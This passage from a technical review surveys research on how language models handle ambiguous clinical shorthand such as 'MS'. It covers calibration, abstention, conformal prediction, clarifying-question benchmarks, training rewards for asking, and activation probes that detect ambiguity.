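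The researchers then added warnings to the questions. The mildest said that some clinical details might be incomplete, and the strongest said that the information might be insufficient to make a diagnosis with certainty. The results show that accuracy barely changed, although the paper's abstract says it fell as uncertainty increased. GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 82% and 84%, and its confidence between 80% and 81%.

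Tahermazandarani and colleagues see this steady confidence as a failure to account for uncertainty. That seems unfair to GPT-5, because the warnings neither removed information nor made the questions harder, so lower confidence would have made its calibration worse. The criticism fits GPT-4o better, because it was already overconfident and the strongest warning lowered its average confidence by only about one point. Telling an assistant that "abbreviations in this note may be ambiguous" may therefore achieve very little.

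### Questions with no right answer

In their other experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the right answer with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", so every other option was wrong. An assistant is in a similar position when its glossary lists several senses of an abbreviation but not the one the writer meant.

GPT-5 chose the new option less often than GPT-4o (19% versus 38% of the time), but its wrong answers more often came with low confidence. Its average confidence fell from 81% to 69%, and about 77% of its wrong answers had a confidence of 80% or lower, compared with 31% for GPT-4o. Software that monitored GPT-5's confidence could therefore often have asked a question instead of accepting a wrong answer.

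The smaller models were worse. Llama 3 stated an average confidence of 97%, but the probability it gave its chosen answer while generating text averaged 28%. A model's stated confidence can therefore differ greatly from its internal signals, which is one reason to build detectors that read its internal state.

The new option, "insufficient information," also described the problem poorly. The questions still contained all the original information, and only the right answer was missing. A model that knew the right answer might have avoided the new option because it wasn't true.

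### Offering "I don't know"

How often models choose such an option depends heavily on its wording. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on two sets of exam questions and a set of difficult real cases from medical journals, replacing the right answer with "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". In the real cases, when the other choices were three wrong answers, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" 51% of the time, "I don't know" 25% and "I need assistance" 20%. "I need assistance" was also chosen least often on average across the models.

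In another test, the instructions told the models to pick "None of the Above" if they could confidently rule out every answer, and "I don't know" if they weren't sure. On average, they chose "I don't know" for only 5% to 9% of questions, depending on the question set, and a wrong answer for 52% to 71%. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time.

Only 4 of the 17 models responded as the researchers expected to an added "I don't know" option, which should have drawn some models away from wrong answers. In the real cases, GPT-5.2's rate of wrong answers rose by about 3 percentage points after the option was added.

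"I need assistance" is the closest of these options to a clarifying question. If models avoid it in practice too, a developer can't rely on an instruction like "ask if you are unsure". Having separate software trigger the question may be safer, perhaps when the model's confidence is low. Guo and colleagues recorded the models' choices but not their confidence, so their results can't show how well that would work.

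Models also did worse with longer lists of answers. In the real cases, average accuracy fell from 71% with one wrong answer to 53% with three. When the right answer was missing, the rate at which models chose "None of the Above" fell from 56% to 26%. This is another reason to rule out unlikely senses before a model chooses.

### Questions with a key fact removed

A question with a key fact removed is closer to a note that doesn't give enough context. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini find and delete the most informative clue in each of about 2,000 medical questions from two collections. The models being tested answered both versions, with and without an option to abstain.

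In a sample of 49 shortened questions, human reviewers judged that a clinician should abstain on 38. Models from the Qwen family abstained on only 5 of those 38, and on 2 of the other 11. Their abstentions were usually right, but they missed 87% of the questions that called for abstaining.

The instructions probably contributed to this. They told the models that one option was correct and asked them to make their "best effort" to select it, which discourages abstaining. A developer who wants an assistant to ask questions should avoid such wording.

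A model that abstains often may still be poor at spotting missing information. Qwen 2.5 7B abstained on 49% of the shortened questions in one collection, but also on 38% of the complete ones. An assistant that behaved like this would ask many unnecessary questions.

GPT-4.1 has an abstention rate of exactly zero in every published setting. The tables show the same zero for all four OpenAI models, even in tests with no option to abstain, so the zeros may be a data-processing fault and don't establish that GPT-4.1 never abstains. GPT-4.1's probabilities for the possible answers are more informative, and Machcha and colleagues analysed them with a method called conformal prediction.

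### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. As *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) explains, a common score is one minus the probability the model assigns to an answer, so likely answers have low scores.

A hospital could apply this to "MS" as follows:

1. Collect 199 past uses of "MS" whose meaning is known.
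2. For each use, record one minus the probability the model gave to the right sense.
3. Sort the 199 scores from lowest to highest and take the 180th. Suppose it is 0.75.
4. For each new use, keep every sense with a score of 0.75 or lower, which means a probability of at least 25%.

If the new use comes from the same mix of notes as the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the other 199. It therefore has at least a 180 in 200 chance, or 90%, of being no higher than the 180th. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, though poor probabilities lead to larger sets.

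The number of senses in the set can then determine what the assistant does. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| New use | Model's probabilities | Senses kept | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Severe MS", with a valve measurement | Mitral stenosis 96%, others 4% | Mitral stenosis | Expands it |
| "PMH: MS, HTN" | Multiple sclerosis 60%, mitral stenosis 35%, others 5% | Multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis | Asks which of the two is meant |
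| "Review MS" | Five senses at 20% each | None | Searches the record, then asks an open question |

When conformal prediction returns a set of two possible expansions, the assistant has both a reason to ask and the options to ask about. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives a medical example in which the method narrows a diagnosis to two diseases at a 95% confidence level. A higher confidence level makes the sets larger, so a hospital that wants fewer errors must accept more questions.

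Machcha and colleagues aimed for 90% and used 30% of their questions to set the threshold. In one collection of five-option questions, GPT-4.1's sets contained 1.9 answers on average. When the key fact was missing, the average rose to 2.7 and accuracy fell from 82% to 69%. GPT-4.1's probabilities reflected the missing information, whether or not the model abstained.

Two changes to the method made this signal disappear. When GPT-4.1 reasoned step by step before answering, its sets contained about 4.6 of the five options, with or without the key fact. The reasoning may have made it almost certain of its answers even when they were wrong, so the method would have had to include nearly every option to reach 90%. Without any reasoning, a different scoring rule, which adds up the probabilities of all the answers at least as likely as the one being scored, gave sets of about 4.5 options. An assistant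 with sets that large would ask about almost everything.

The method also needs a score for every possible sense, and commercial models don't always supply one, which is why Machcha and colleagues had to leave out OpenAI's reasoning models. A developer could ask such a model to state a probability for each sense instead, though the sets may then be larger.

### How a 90% guarantee can miss rare senses

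The 90% guarantee is an average over all cases. *Quantifying central canal stenosis prediction uncertainty in SpineNet with conformal prediction*, a study of spinal scans, warns that the rate may fall below 90% for particular groups of patients. According to *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024), some enthusiasts wrongly say the guarantee applies to each case, which is impossible without further assumptions.

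For abbreviations, this is a serious weakness. In the larger set used by Aithal and colleagues, 9.7% of cases were overshadowed. A program that always offered the most common sense would be right 90.3% of the time, so it would meet the 90% target without ever asking a question, but it would get every overshadowed case wrong.

A hospital could set a separate threshold for each sense, so that mitral stenosis has its own 90% target. That requires enough past examples of each rare sense, and these are hard to find. Thresholds also need resetting when the notes change, since one based on heart clinic notes may not work in a neurology clinic.

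A large set can reflect a model's ignorance as well as ambiguity in the text. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* says that researchers commonly associate large sets with ambiguity, and that sets should grow when an input fits several categories. But on the same complete exam questions, GPT-4.1's sets averaged 1.9 answers and those of the small Llama 3.2 1B averaged 4.0. That difference must come from the models, and much of it is probably ignorance. An assistant with a large set should therefore look the term up before it asks the user.

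It is also unclear how people would use these sets. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) suggests that a set may be better than a single answer with a confidence figure at showing that several answers fit the evidence, but there is still no clear account, it adds, of how sets affect decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty. A doctor who sees "multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis" might check the record or just pick the first option.

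Nobody appears to have published a test of conformal prediction on clinical abbreviations. The closest study, *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026), uses it to accept or reject facts that language models extract from drug labels and radiology reports, while limiting the share of accepted facts that are wrong. An assistant could treat expansions the same way, writing out the accepted ones and checking or asking about the rest. According to the study, calibration varies between tasks and types of information, which makes it hard to set one threshold for everything. Drug names and body parts may need different thresholds even within the same note.

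## An experiment on models that notice ambiguity and answer anyway

A model can recognise that a question is ambiguous and still answer it without asking what the user meant. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) measured both behaviours in the same ten models. Eight of the ten recognised at least 60% of ambiguous questions when told to look for ambiguity. When the task was to answer, none asked a clarifying question more than about 5% of the time.

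### The two tasks

Su and Cardie randomly sampled 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions that people typed into Google. Annotators had marked 575 as ambiguous and 425 as clear. For example, "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses played the part in 1982, 1999 and 2014.

In one task, the models answered the questions. In the other, they read a definition of ambiguity and judged whether each question met it. Another model, GPT-5 nano, checked the replies from the first task for answers, refusals and clarifying questions.

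| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions on which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65% | 61% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60% | 49% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61% | 41% | 0.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% |
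| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68% | 63% | 0.3% |

Seven of the ten models answered more than 95% of the ambiguous questions, and the lowest rate was 86%. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but it also did so on 5.4% of the clear questions, so its requests didn't show that it had noticed an ambiguity.

Some of this reluctance may come from following instructions. Su and Cardie write that the first task told the models to answer directly, and nobody was there to reply to a question. A direct answer also does little harm in trivia, where a model can name all three actresses in one sentence. The experiment has no separate category for replies that cover several readings or state an assumption, although either could help the user as much as a question would.

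The checking model's labels may hide some replies of this kind. The checking model marked 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions as containing an answer, 0.3% as containing a clarifying question and none as refusals. At least 99.2% should therefore count as plain answers, but only 91.7% received that label. Perhaps the checking model did not apply it to answers that mentioned more than one reading.

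All ten models are old by the standards of late 2026. An appendix table lists Claude 4.5 models where the main text lists Claude 3.5, so it is unclear which versions Su and Cardie tested.

### What retrieved text did

Su and Cardie repeated both tasks with passages from Wikipedia attached to each question. The passages made the answers more accurate, by about 13 percentage points on clear questions and 9 on ambiguous ones. They also made clarifying questions even rarer, and no model asked them more often than before. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate on ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%.

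An encyclopaedia can't settle what a user meant, so the passages were not a good reason to ask fewer clarifying questions. GPT-4o also recognised only 62% of the ambiguous questions when it had the passages, compared with 80% without them. Su and Cardie suspect that models take supporting text as a sign that a question is answerable.

An assistant that searches a patient's record before it asks could make the same mistake. If a search for "MS" returns a page about multiple sclerosis treatment, the assistant can write a fluent summary whether or not the writer meant that disease. Developers should therefore test how often the assistant asks, both with and without the record attached.

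### False alarms

Six of the ten models labelled more than half of the clear questions ambiguous. Qwen 2.5 14B applied the label to 70% of the ambiguous questions and 68% of the clear ones, so its label was almost useless for telling them apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 separated the two groups best, with a gap of about 24 percentage points. "Knowing but not showing" therefore gives several of these models too much credit, because they labelled most questions ambiguous whether or not they were.

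The test may exaggerate the problem somewhat. Its broad definition of ambiguity includes any question that "could refer to different entities, time periods, or contexts", and the annotators may have missed some real ambiguities. But the models struggled even with questions that people had rewritten to remove the ambiguity. GPT-4o called 65% of them ambiguous. An assistant that relied on GPT-4o's judgement might ask a doctor what "MS" meant, then ask again after getting a clear reply.

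False alarms do more damage when real ambiguity is rare. Suppose an assistant reads 1,000 abbreviations, 50 of which are ambiguous in context. It flags 70% of the ambiguous ones, or 35, but also half of the 950 clear ones, or 475. It therefore asks 510 questions, of which only 35 are needed, and still misses 15 ambiguous terms.

| Ambiguous terms caught | Clear terms flagged | Questions asked | Questions needed | Share needed |
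|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 510 | 35 | 7% |
| 90% | 50% | 520 | 45 | 9% |
| 70% | 10% | 130 | 35 | 27% |
| 70% | 1% | About 45 | 35 | 79% |

Cutting false alarms greatly raises the share of an assistant's questions that are useful, while catching more ambiguous terms barely raises it. This is hard to see in Su and Cardie's sample because more than half of its questions are ambiguous. If an assistant had the same 70% catch rate and 50% false alarm rate on that sample, about 65% of its questions would be needed.

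The results are mildly encouraging for clinical shorthand. One type of ambiguity in the experiment was several things sharing a name. Almost all the models gave this as the reason a question was ambiguous more often than people did, and they noticed less often than people that a question left its scope open. "MS" is close to the type that the models look for most readily, but nobody has shown that this makes them better at spotting it in a hospital note.

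### Newer models

More recent models also rarely ask. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 asked for clarification on 5.1% of the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, about the same as Claude 3.5 Haiku.

They also built a test from 250 complete, real requests to a commercial AI assistant. They made two vaguer versions of each request, one that obscured the goal and one that also removed some of the details. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points became "Help me work on this article". GPT-5.4 asked a question on 10.8% of the vaguest versions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 3.6%. All three models now have successors.

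Models behave very differently when the task is an interview. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had 31 models question simulated patients in 333 cases that clinicians wrote. Each case lists topics, usually about four, that the model must raise itself. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol raised 90.8% of them, GPT-6 Astra 88.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 84.4%.

Some models appear in both kinds of test. GPT-5.4 raised 73.5% of the required topics with patients. GPT-4o raised 79.5%, but it asked about only 0.5% of Su and Cardie's ambiguous questions. These models can clearly ask, but whether they do depends largely on the task. Missing information is obvious in an interview but harder to notice in a note containing "MS", because the note looks complete.

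Consultations were often incomplete despite high coverage of the topics. Claude Opus 5 had the best overall result, but it met every requirement in only 29.4% of cases, partly because it carried out all the required tests and record checks in only 44.1%.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench tests models on 5,000 health conversations, and doctors wrote the criteria for marking each reply. One of its seven themes, context seeking, tests whether a model notices missing clinical details and asks for them (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025, *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*).

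The criteria can also reward a model for not asking. In one conversation, a clinician describes a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis whose oxygen level keeps falling. The patient needs urgent help, so a reply earns points if it doesn't seek unnecessary context. A benchmark that gave points for every question would reward the wrong behavior in such cases.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested their own company's medical assistant, DR. INFO, on the 1,000 hardest conversations. It scored 0.68 overall and 0.62 on context seeking, the second-lowest of its five measures. Context seeking also covers how well a reply suits the user's role and region, so the 0.62 doesn't measure how often the assistant asked when it should have.

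Scores for newer general models are harder to interpret. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol 59.1 out of 100 and Claude Opus 5 57.8 on HealthBench Professional, a version built from clinicians' conversations. These totals combine everything the criteria cover, so a model could score well without asking much. Newer models also don't always do better. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which covers the mental health conversations, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.591, below the earlier Claude Opus 5 at 0.620.

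HealthBench Professional grades only the model's next reply. A clarifying question therefore gets credit only if the doctors' criteria call for it, and the better answer it might lead to gets none. The scores above include a deduction of about three points for every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000, so a reply that covers every possible reading at length loses points.

### Why training may discourage questions

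Judging one reply at a time may also explain why models seldom ask. AI companies commonly train chatbots on the preferences of raters, who read a conversation so far, compare possible next replies and pick the better one. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that this favours answers over questions. A rater can see that an answer is complete, but can't see what a clarifying question would lead to. A confident summary that says "multiple sclerosis" looks more helpful than "Which MS do you mean?", and a rater who didn't write the note has no reason to object to the guess.

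Su and Cardie also blame the rewards used in training. The explanation is plausible, but neither paper tests whether it accounts for the behaviour of commercial models. Zhang, Bao and colleagues found some indirect support for it. A prompt that encouraged Qwen 3.5 27B to ask raised its rate of asking on the vaguest requests from 2% to 47%, so the model was able to ask but seldom did.

The remedy that Zhang, Knox and Choi propose is to judge a question by the answer it leads to. Their method works like this:

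1. The model produces a direct answer and several clarifying questions.
2. Simulated users reply to each question, with one user for each meaning the request could have.
3. The model answers each user.
4. Each opening reply gets a score equal to the share of users who received the answer they wanted. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

Suppose one doctor uses "MS" for multiple sclerosis and another uses it for mitral stenosis. A direct answer scores 0.5 because it can satisfy only one of them, while a question that offers both meanings scores 1 because it can satisfy both. If both doctors use "BP" for blood pressure, asking and answering both score 1, and the tie-break trains the model not to ask.

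The researchers tested this on three small models with seven or eight billion parameters. They measured answers with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a model omits expected answers or adds wrong ones. When the models always asked a question first, they scored 33 to 37 after this training, compared with 28 to 31 after training with a reward model that had learned from single replies.

The method was much less successful at teaching a model when to ask. A Llama 2 model that could choose whether to ask did so 56% of the time. Its choices matched the annotators' labels in 53.7% of cases, while random choices at the same rate matched in 52.1%. The model had learned very little about ambiguity but something about its own knowledge, since it did better at recognising clear questions that it could already answer correctly.

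### Training results from 2025 and 2026

Later methods give a model credit for each useful question. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) rewards a question if it draws out information the assistant didn't already have. In *SpeakRL* (2025), training on when and what to ask raised the task success rate by 80% over the original model and shortened the conversations. *When and What to Ask* (2026) comes closest to medicine because its training data includes medical exam questions with details removed. The model earns credit when its questions cover the missing details.

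Zhang, Bao and colleagues worked out their rewards in advance. For each vague request, a separate model that could see the missing information proposed several questions, and a simulated user replied to each. This produced a map of possible conversations. A question that drew out something new then received this reward:

*R* = α × min(*k*, *k*ₘₐₓ) + average of (*F* − λ*L*)

Here *k* is the number of missing facts the question drew out, and *k*ₘₐₓ caps the credit for any one question. The average covers a sample of the conversations that could follow. *F* measures how well the final answer matches the full request, *L* is the length of the conversation, and λ is the penalty for each extra turn. The constant α sets the weight of the immediate gain. Training then favours questions that scored higher than the alternatives at the same point in the conversation.

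The table shows how often Qwen 3.5 27B asked a question under each approach.

| Approach | Goal obscured | Goal obscured and details removed | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Prompt that encourages questions | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts, a planning method that needs no training | 58.8% | 62.4% | 56.4% |
| Training on the highest-reward conversations | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
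| Training with the reward above | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The prompt made the model ask about complete requests slightly more often than about requests with an obscured goal. A hospital that only adds "ask if anything is unclear" to an assistant's instructions may likewise get an assistant that asks many more questions but is no better at choosing when to ask. Training did far better. If its rates of 88.4% and 5.2% held for the 1,000 abbreviations above, the assistant would ask roughly 94 questions, and 44 of them would be needed.

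The results probably wouldn't carry over to clinical use. The training and test requests came from the same source, and the simulated user always cooperated, whereas a busy doctor may ignore a question or answer it carelessly. On AmbigQA, the trained model asked for clarification on only 16.3% of the ambiguous questions. A version built on Google's Gemma 3 27B reached 34.4%, but its published scores imply that only about 64% of the questions it asked about were ambiguous. In Su and Cardie's sample from AmbigQA, 57.5% of questions were ambiguous, so choosing at random which ones to ask about would have been almost as accurate. Training a model to notice missing details may not teach it to notice that a word has two meanings.

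### How people handle ambiguous wording

People often don't ask either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) studied 100 typed conversations from a building game in Minecraft. One player, the architect, could see the target structure and gave instructions to the other, the builder, who placed the blocks.

The conversations contained 16 phrases that could refer to more than one object or place, such as "the red end" of a structure with red at both ends. No builder asked directly about any of them, though builders did ask about missing parts of the task, such as "what color blocks?" More than three-quarters of the conversations contained at least one clarifying question.

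Builders also tended to act first and then check with "like that?". This usually worked, though one builder misunderstood "the previous one" and had to redo the work. It is efficient in a game where a player can remove a misplaced block in a second. A doctor can check a draft summary or an unsigned order in the same way, provided the assistant shows which meaning it chose, but checking after a nurse has given the wrong drug is too late.

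Many ambiguous phrases didn't need a clarifying question. For example, when an architect wrote "that's perfect", it hardly mattered whether "that" meant the last block or the whole tower.

Llama 3.3 70B asked relevant questions about 5 of the 16 phrases, more than any other model. The models were told they must include a question if an instruction was potentially unclear, while the human builders had no such rule in front of them at every turn, so the result doesn't show that models are naturally more careful than people.

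### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's written policy has favoured asking for some time. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists a guideline from the 2025 version: "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." In the April 2025 text, OpenAI (2025) told models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. An order for "MS 4 IV" is similar, since the action depends entirely on one assumption and may be impossible to undo.

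The October 2026 revision puts more weight on context. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how earlier conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's view of what people intend. Remembering what a cardiologist means by "MS" could spare them from explaining it every day, but the remembered meaning could be wrong for the next patient. Mowshowitz considers the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the revision alone is unlikely to change how often models ask.

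KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that its models in public use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A hospital that wants an assistant to ask about ambiguous orders would need to test the assistant on the hospital's own notes.

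## A detector that triggers a question before the answer

Since models rarely ask on their own, separate software could monitor the model and trigger the question. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, built such a detector for medical questions. It uses the numbers a model computes internally while processing a question, and requests clarification before the model answers. The detector separated vague questions from clear ones almost perfectly. But a language model had written the vague questions, so the result doesn't show that the detector would notice an "MS" with two possible meanings.

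### Making clear questions vague

The researchers needed pairs of questions that differed only in clarity. They took multiple-choice questions from three medical exam collections and had a language model such as GPT-4o make each one vaguer by leaving out clinical details, replacing precise words with general ones, or adding a mild contradiction. One example in the model's instructions changes a 25-year-old with asthma who becomes breathless after taking aspirin into "A woman has trouble breathing after taking a medicine". The researchers called the collection CV-MedBench, where "CV" stands for "Clear-to-Vague". Two people checked a sample of 200 rewrites and judged the ambiguity genuine in 96% of their verdicts.

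### From activations to a score

Liu and colleagues define ambiguity as the entropy of the possible answers to a question:

*U*(*x*) = −Σ *p*(*y* | *x*) log *p*(*y* | *x*)

Here *x* is the question, *y* is a possible answer, and *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that *y* is right, given only what the question contains. Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. If "MS" certainly means multiple sclerosis, the entropy is 0. If multiple sclerosis and mitral stenosis are equally likely, it is 1 bit. If the odds are 95 to 5, it is about 0.29 bits.

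The detector doesn't calculate this entropy. Instead, the researchers labelled every clear question 0 and every vague one 1, and trained a simple classifier to predict the label. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every piece of the text. The classifier uses the activations at the last piece of the question:

*û* = σ(**w** · **a** + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

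The list **a** holds the activations, **w** holds one weight for each of them, and *b* is a constant. The function σ turns the total into a score *û* between 0 and 1. Training adjusts **w** and *b* to reduce a penalty of −log *û* for a vague question and −log(1 − *û*) for a clear one. With natural logarithms, a vague question that scores 0.9 has a penalty of 0.11, and one that scores 0.1 has a penalty of 2.3. The language model doesn't change. The classifier is called the AU-Probe, after aleatoric uncertainty.

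To choose a layer, they trained a separate classifier on each one and kept the layer with the highest AUROC. This was layer 9 for Qwen 2.5 7B, 11 for Bio-Medical-Llama 3 8B, 30 for BioMistral 7B and 32 for Llama 3.1 8B. The system then works in two stages:

1. The model processes the question and the probe scores it. If the score is above 0.5, the system asks the user for more information and scores the clarified question.
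2. Once the score is 0.5 or lower, the model answers.

The researchers tried five thresholds and chose 0.5 because it classified the most validation questions correctly. In their example, a user asks how to treat an itchy red rash, and the question scores 0.82. The user then explains that the rash appeared after they tried a new scented lotion, the score falls to 0.39, and the model suggests hydrocortisone cream.

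The clarification request in this example asks broadly for the user's age, symptoms, medical history, medicines and recent exposures, because a single score doesn't show which detail is missing. A doctor who got a similarly broad request about "PMH: MS, HTN" might not realise that "MS" was the ambiguous term.

The probe is fast enough for an ordering system. It took about 1.1 to 1.2 seconds per question, including the time to answer, while methods that generate several answers took 10 to 35 seconds.

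### What the gains measure

The paper reports an average AUROC improvement of 49.24% and an average accuracy improvement of 9.48% over baselines. The first figure is relative and the second is in percentage points. These averages cover four models and three test sets:

| Measure | Compared with | Other method | Probe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | The best other method in each test | 0.67 | 0.98 | 49.24% (relative) |
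| Accuracy | Never asking | 51.3% | 60.8% | 9.48 points |
| Accuracy | Asking when the model rates a question unclear | 55.0% | 60.8% | 5.8 points |

The AUROC test compared the probe with six other methods. Four used the probabilities of the model's answer or the differences between several answers, and a fifth added signals from inside the model. The sixth, ASK4CONF, had the model state how clear the question was. None of the six was trained on the rewritten questions, whereas the probe was trained on 960 examples of clear and rewritten questions. Most of the six methods also measure total uncertainty, so their scores reflect gaps in the model's knowledge as well as ambiguity in the question.

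In the accuracy test, when a method flagged a vague question, the researchers replaced it with the original clear one instead of asking a user to clarify it. Every clarification was therefore complete, correct and in the examiners' own words, which is far more than a busy doctor would provide.

The accuracy test also contained only vague questions, so asking was never a mistake. A program that asked every time would probably have done at least as well as the probe. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the system asked, so the number of unnecessary questions is unknown.

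The near-perfect AUROC suggests that the number could be low on similar exam questions with the right threshold. But that threshold may not work on new material. On MedExQA, a test set covering specialties absent from training, such as occupational therapy, Qwen's AUROC was still 0.999, but its expected calibration error was 0.25, compared with 0.05 on MedQA. The probe still ranked the questions almost perfectly, but its scores had shifted, so a hospital would have to reset the threshold using its own notes.

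### Rewritten questions and naturally ambiguous ones

The probe may have learned to recognise the style of the rewrites. In a published example about a pregnant woman with pain on urinating, the rewrite cuts the question from about 95 words to 37 and removes every number. Counting words or digits might separate many such pairs, but the researchers did not include that check. Ambiguous shorthand often has the opposite style. For example, "MS 4 IV now" is technical and contains a number, so the probe might treat it as clear.

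Other research gives some support to this worry. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained similar classifiers on pairs of ambiguous and clear questions, and the classifiers were right 91% to 97% of the time. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) object to tests that compare ambiguous questions with clarified versions, because clarifying a question changes its wording in systematic ways. A classifier can then succeed by detecting the wording rather than the ambiguity.

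Staliūnaitė and colleagues instead compared naturally ambiguous questions with different questions that were already clear. They got an AUROC of 0.73 using the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on AmbigQA, the collection of Google queries that Su and Cardie used. On two other collections, their best AUROCs from activations were 0.56 and 0.60. Zhang, Duan and colleagues' classifier for the same model was 91% accurate on AmbigQA pairs. The two studies took activations from different points in the text and used different measures, so the comparison is rough.

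Methods that don't need activations also struggle with natural ambiguity. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, argue that a model that rephrases a question may settle on one meaning, removing the ambiguity before anyone measures it. Their software makes small mechanical changes to the question, such as replacing a word with a synonym, and checks whether the answers differ. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, have a model list possible clarifications, group those that mean the same thing and calculate the entropy of the groups.

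| Study | Ambiguous questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Exam questions that a model made vague | 0.89 to 1.00 |
| Staliūnaitė and colleagues | Google queries | 0.73 |
| Chen and colleagues | Google queries and questions about a passage | 0.50 to 0.65 |
| Nahum and colleagues | Google queries, questions about images and database requests | 0.63 on average |

Labeling errors may explain some of the shortfall, since AmbigQA's annotators missed some valid meanings. But the contrast makes the probe unlikely to do nearly as well on real notes as on rewritten exam questions.

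Liu and colleagues tested whether the probe transfers between exam collections, and its AUROC stayed above 0.85, but all three collections had gone through the same rewriting process. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examined related probes that predict whether an answer is correct. Probes trained on one task could mostly no longer separate right from wrong answers on another, although probes trained on that second task could still do well.

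A hospital would therefore probably need to train a probe on its own ambiguous notes. It may not need many examples, because the AU-Probe beat the other methods even with 64 training examples. The hospital would also need access to the model's activations, which companies that sell models online generally don't provide.

### Meanings the model doesn't know

A model may also fail to detect an ambiguity because it knows only one of the meanings. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) distinguishes *world ambiguity*, the number of valid answers a question has, from *model ambiguity*, the number of those answers that a particular model can give. In the paper's example, the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book* has two valid answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. The world ambiguity is therefore two, but the model ambiguity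 is one for a model that knows only the later film.

Their method, CircleClar, estimates model ambiguity using only the text that a model returns, so it also works with commercial models:

1. The model lists all the plausible answers to a question, several times.
2. For each answer, it writes a clarified question to which only that answer would be right.
3. It answers each clarified question several times. The method keeps the original answer only if the model returns to it often enough.

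The model should abstain if no answers survive, answer if one does, and ask if several do. In 7 of 12 comparisons, CircleClar was better than the alternative methods at recovering the set of answers a model could give. It can still fail when a model repeats the same factual error every time.

This rule could be dangerous for shorthand. If a model's only reading of "MS" is multiple sclerosis, it has one possible answer, so under the rule it would answer without asking, even if the writer meant mitral stenosis. A dictionary or local glossary can supply the missing meaning, so the assistant should check one before applying the rule.

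Researchers also disagree about whether two meanings that lead to the same answer should count as ambiguity. Tang and colleagues treat them as one, which avoids pointless questions about terms such as "SA" in a drug name. Nahum and colleagues count them separately because the difference may matter later in the conversation. If a nurse asks whether a patient with "MS" needs a specialist, the answer may be yes for either disease, but the next question may be which specialist to call. Counting the meanings separately is safer for a summary that other people will reuse.

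### Finding the ambiguous words

A useful clarifying question has to identify the word causing the ambiguity. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) introduces a method for this called ShaQ. One model marks phrases that might be ambiguous, and another writes possible meanings for each. A third answers the original question under every combination of meanings, and a fourth groups the answers. The software then calculates how much fixing each phrase's meaning reduces the entropy of the answers.

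The effect of clarifying one phrase can depend on whether the others are already clear. ShaQ therefore uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages a phrase's contribution over every possible order of clarifying the phrases. Suppose a note says "MS with CP", and clarifying "MS" alone removes 0.5 bits of entropy, clarifying "CP" alone removes 0.1, and clarifying both removes 1.0.

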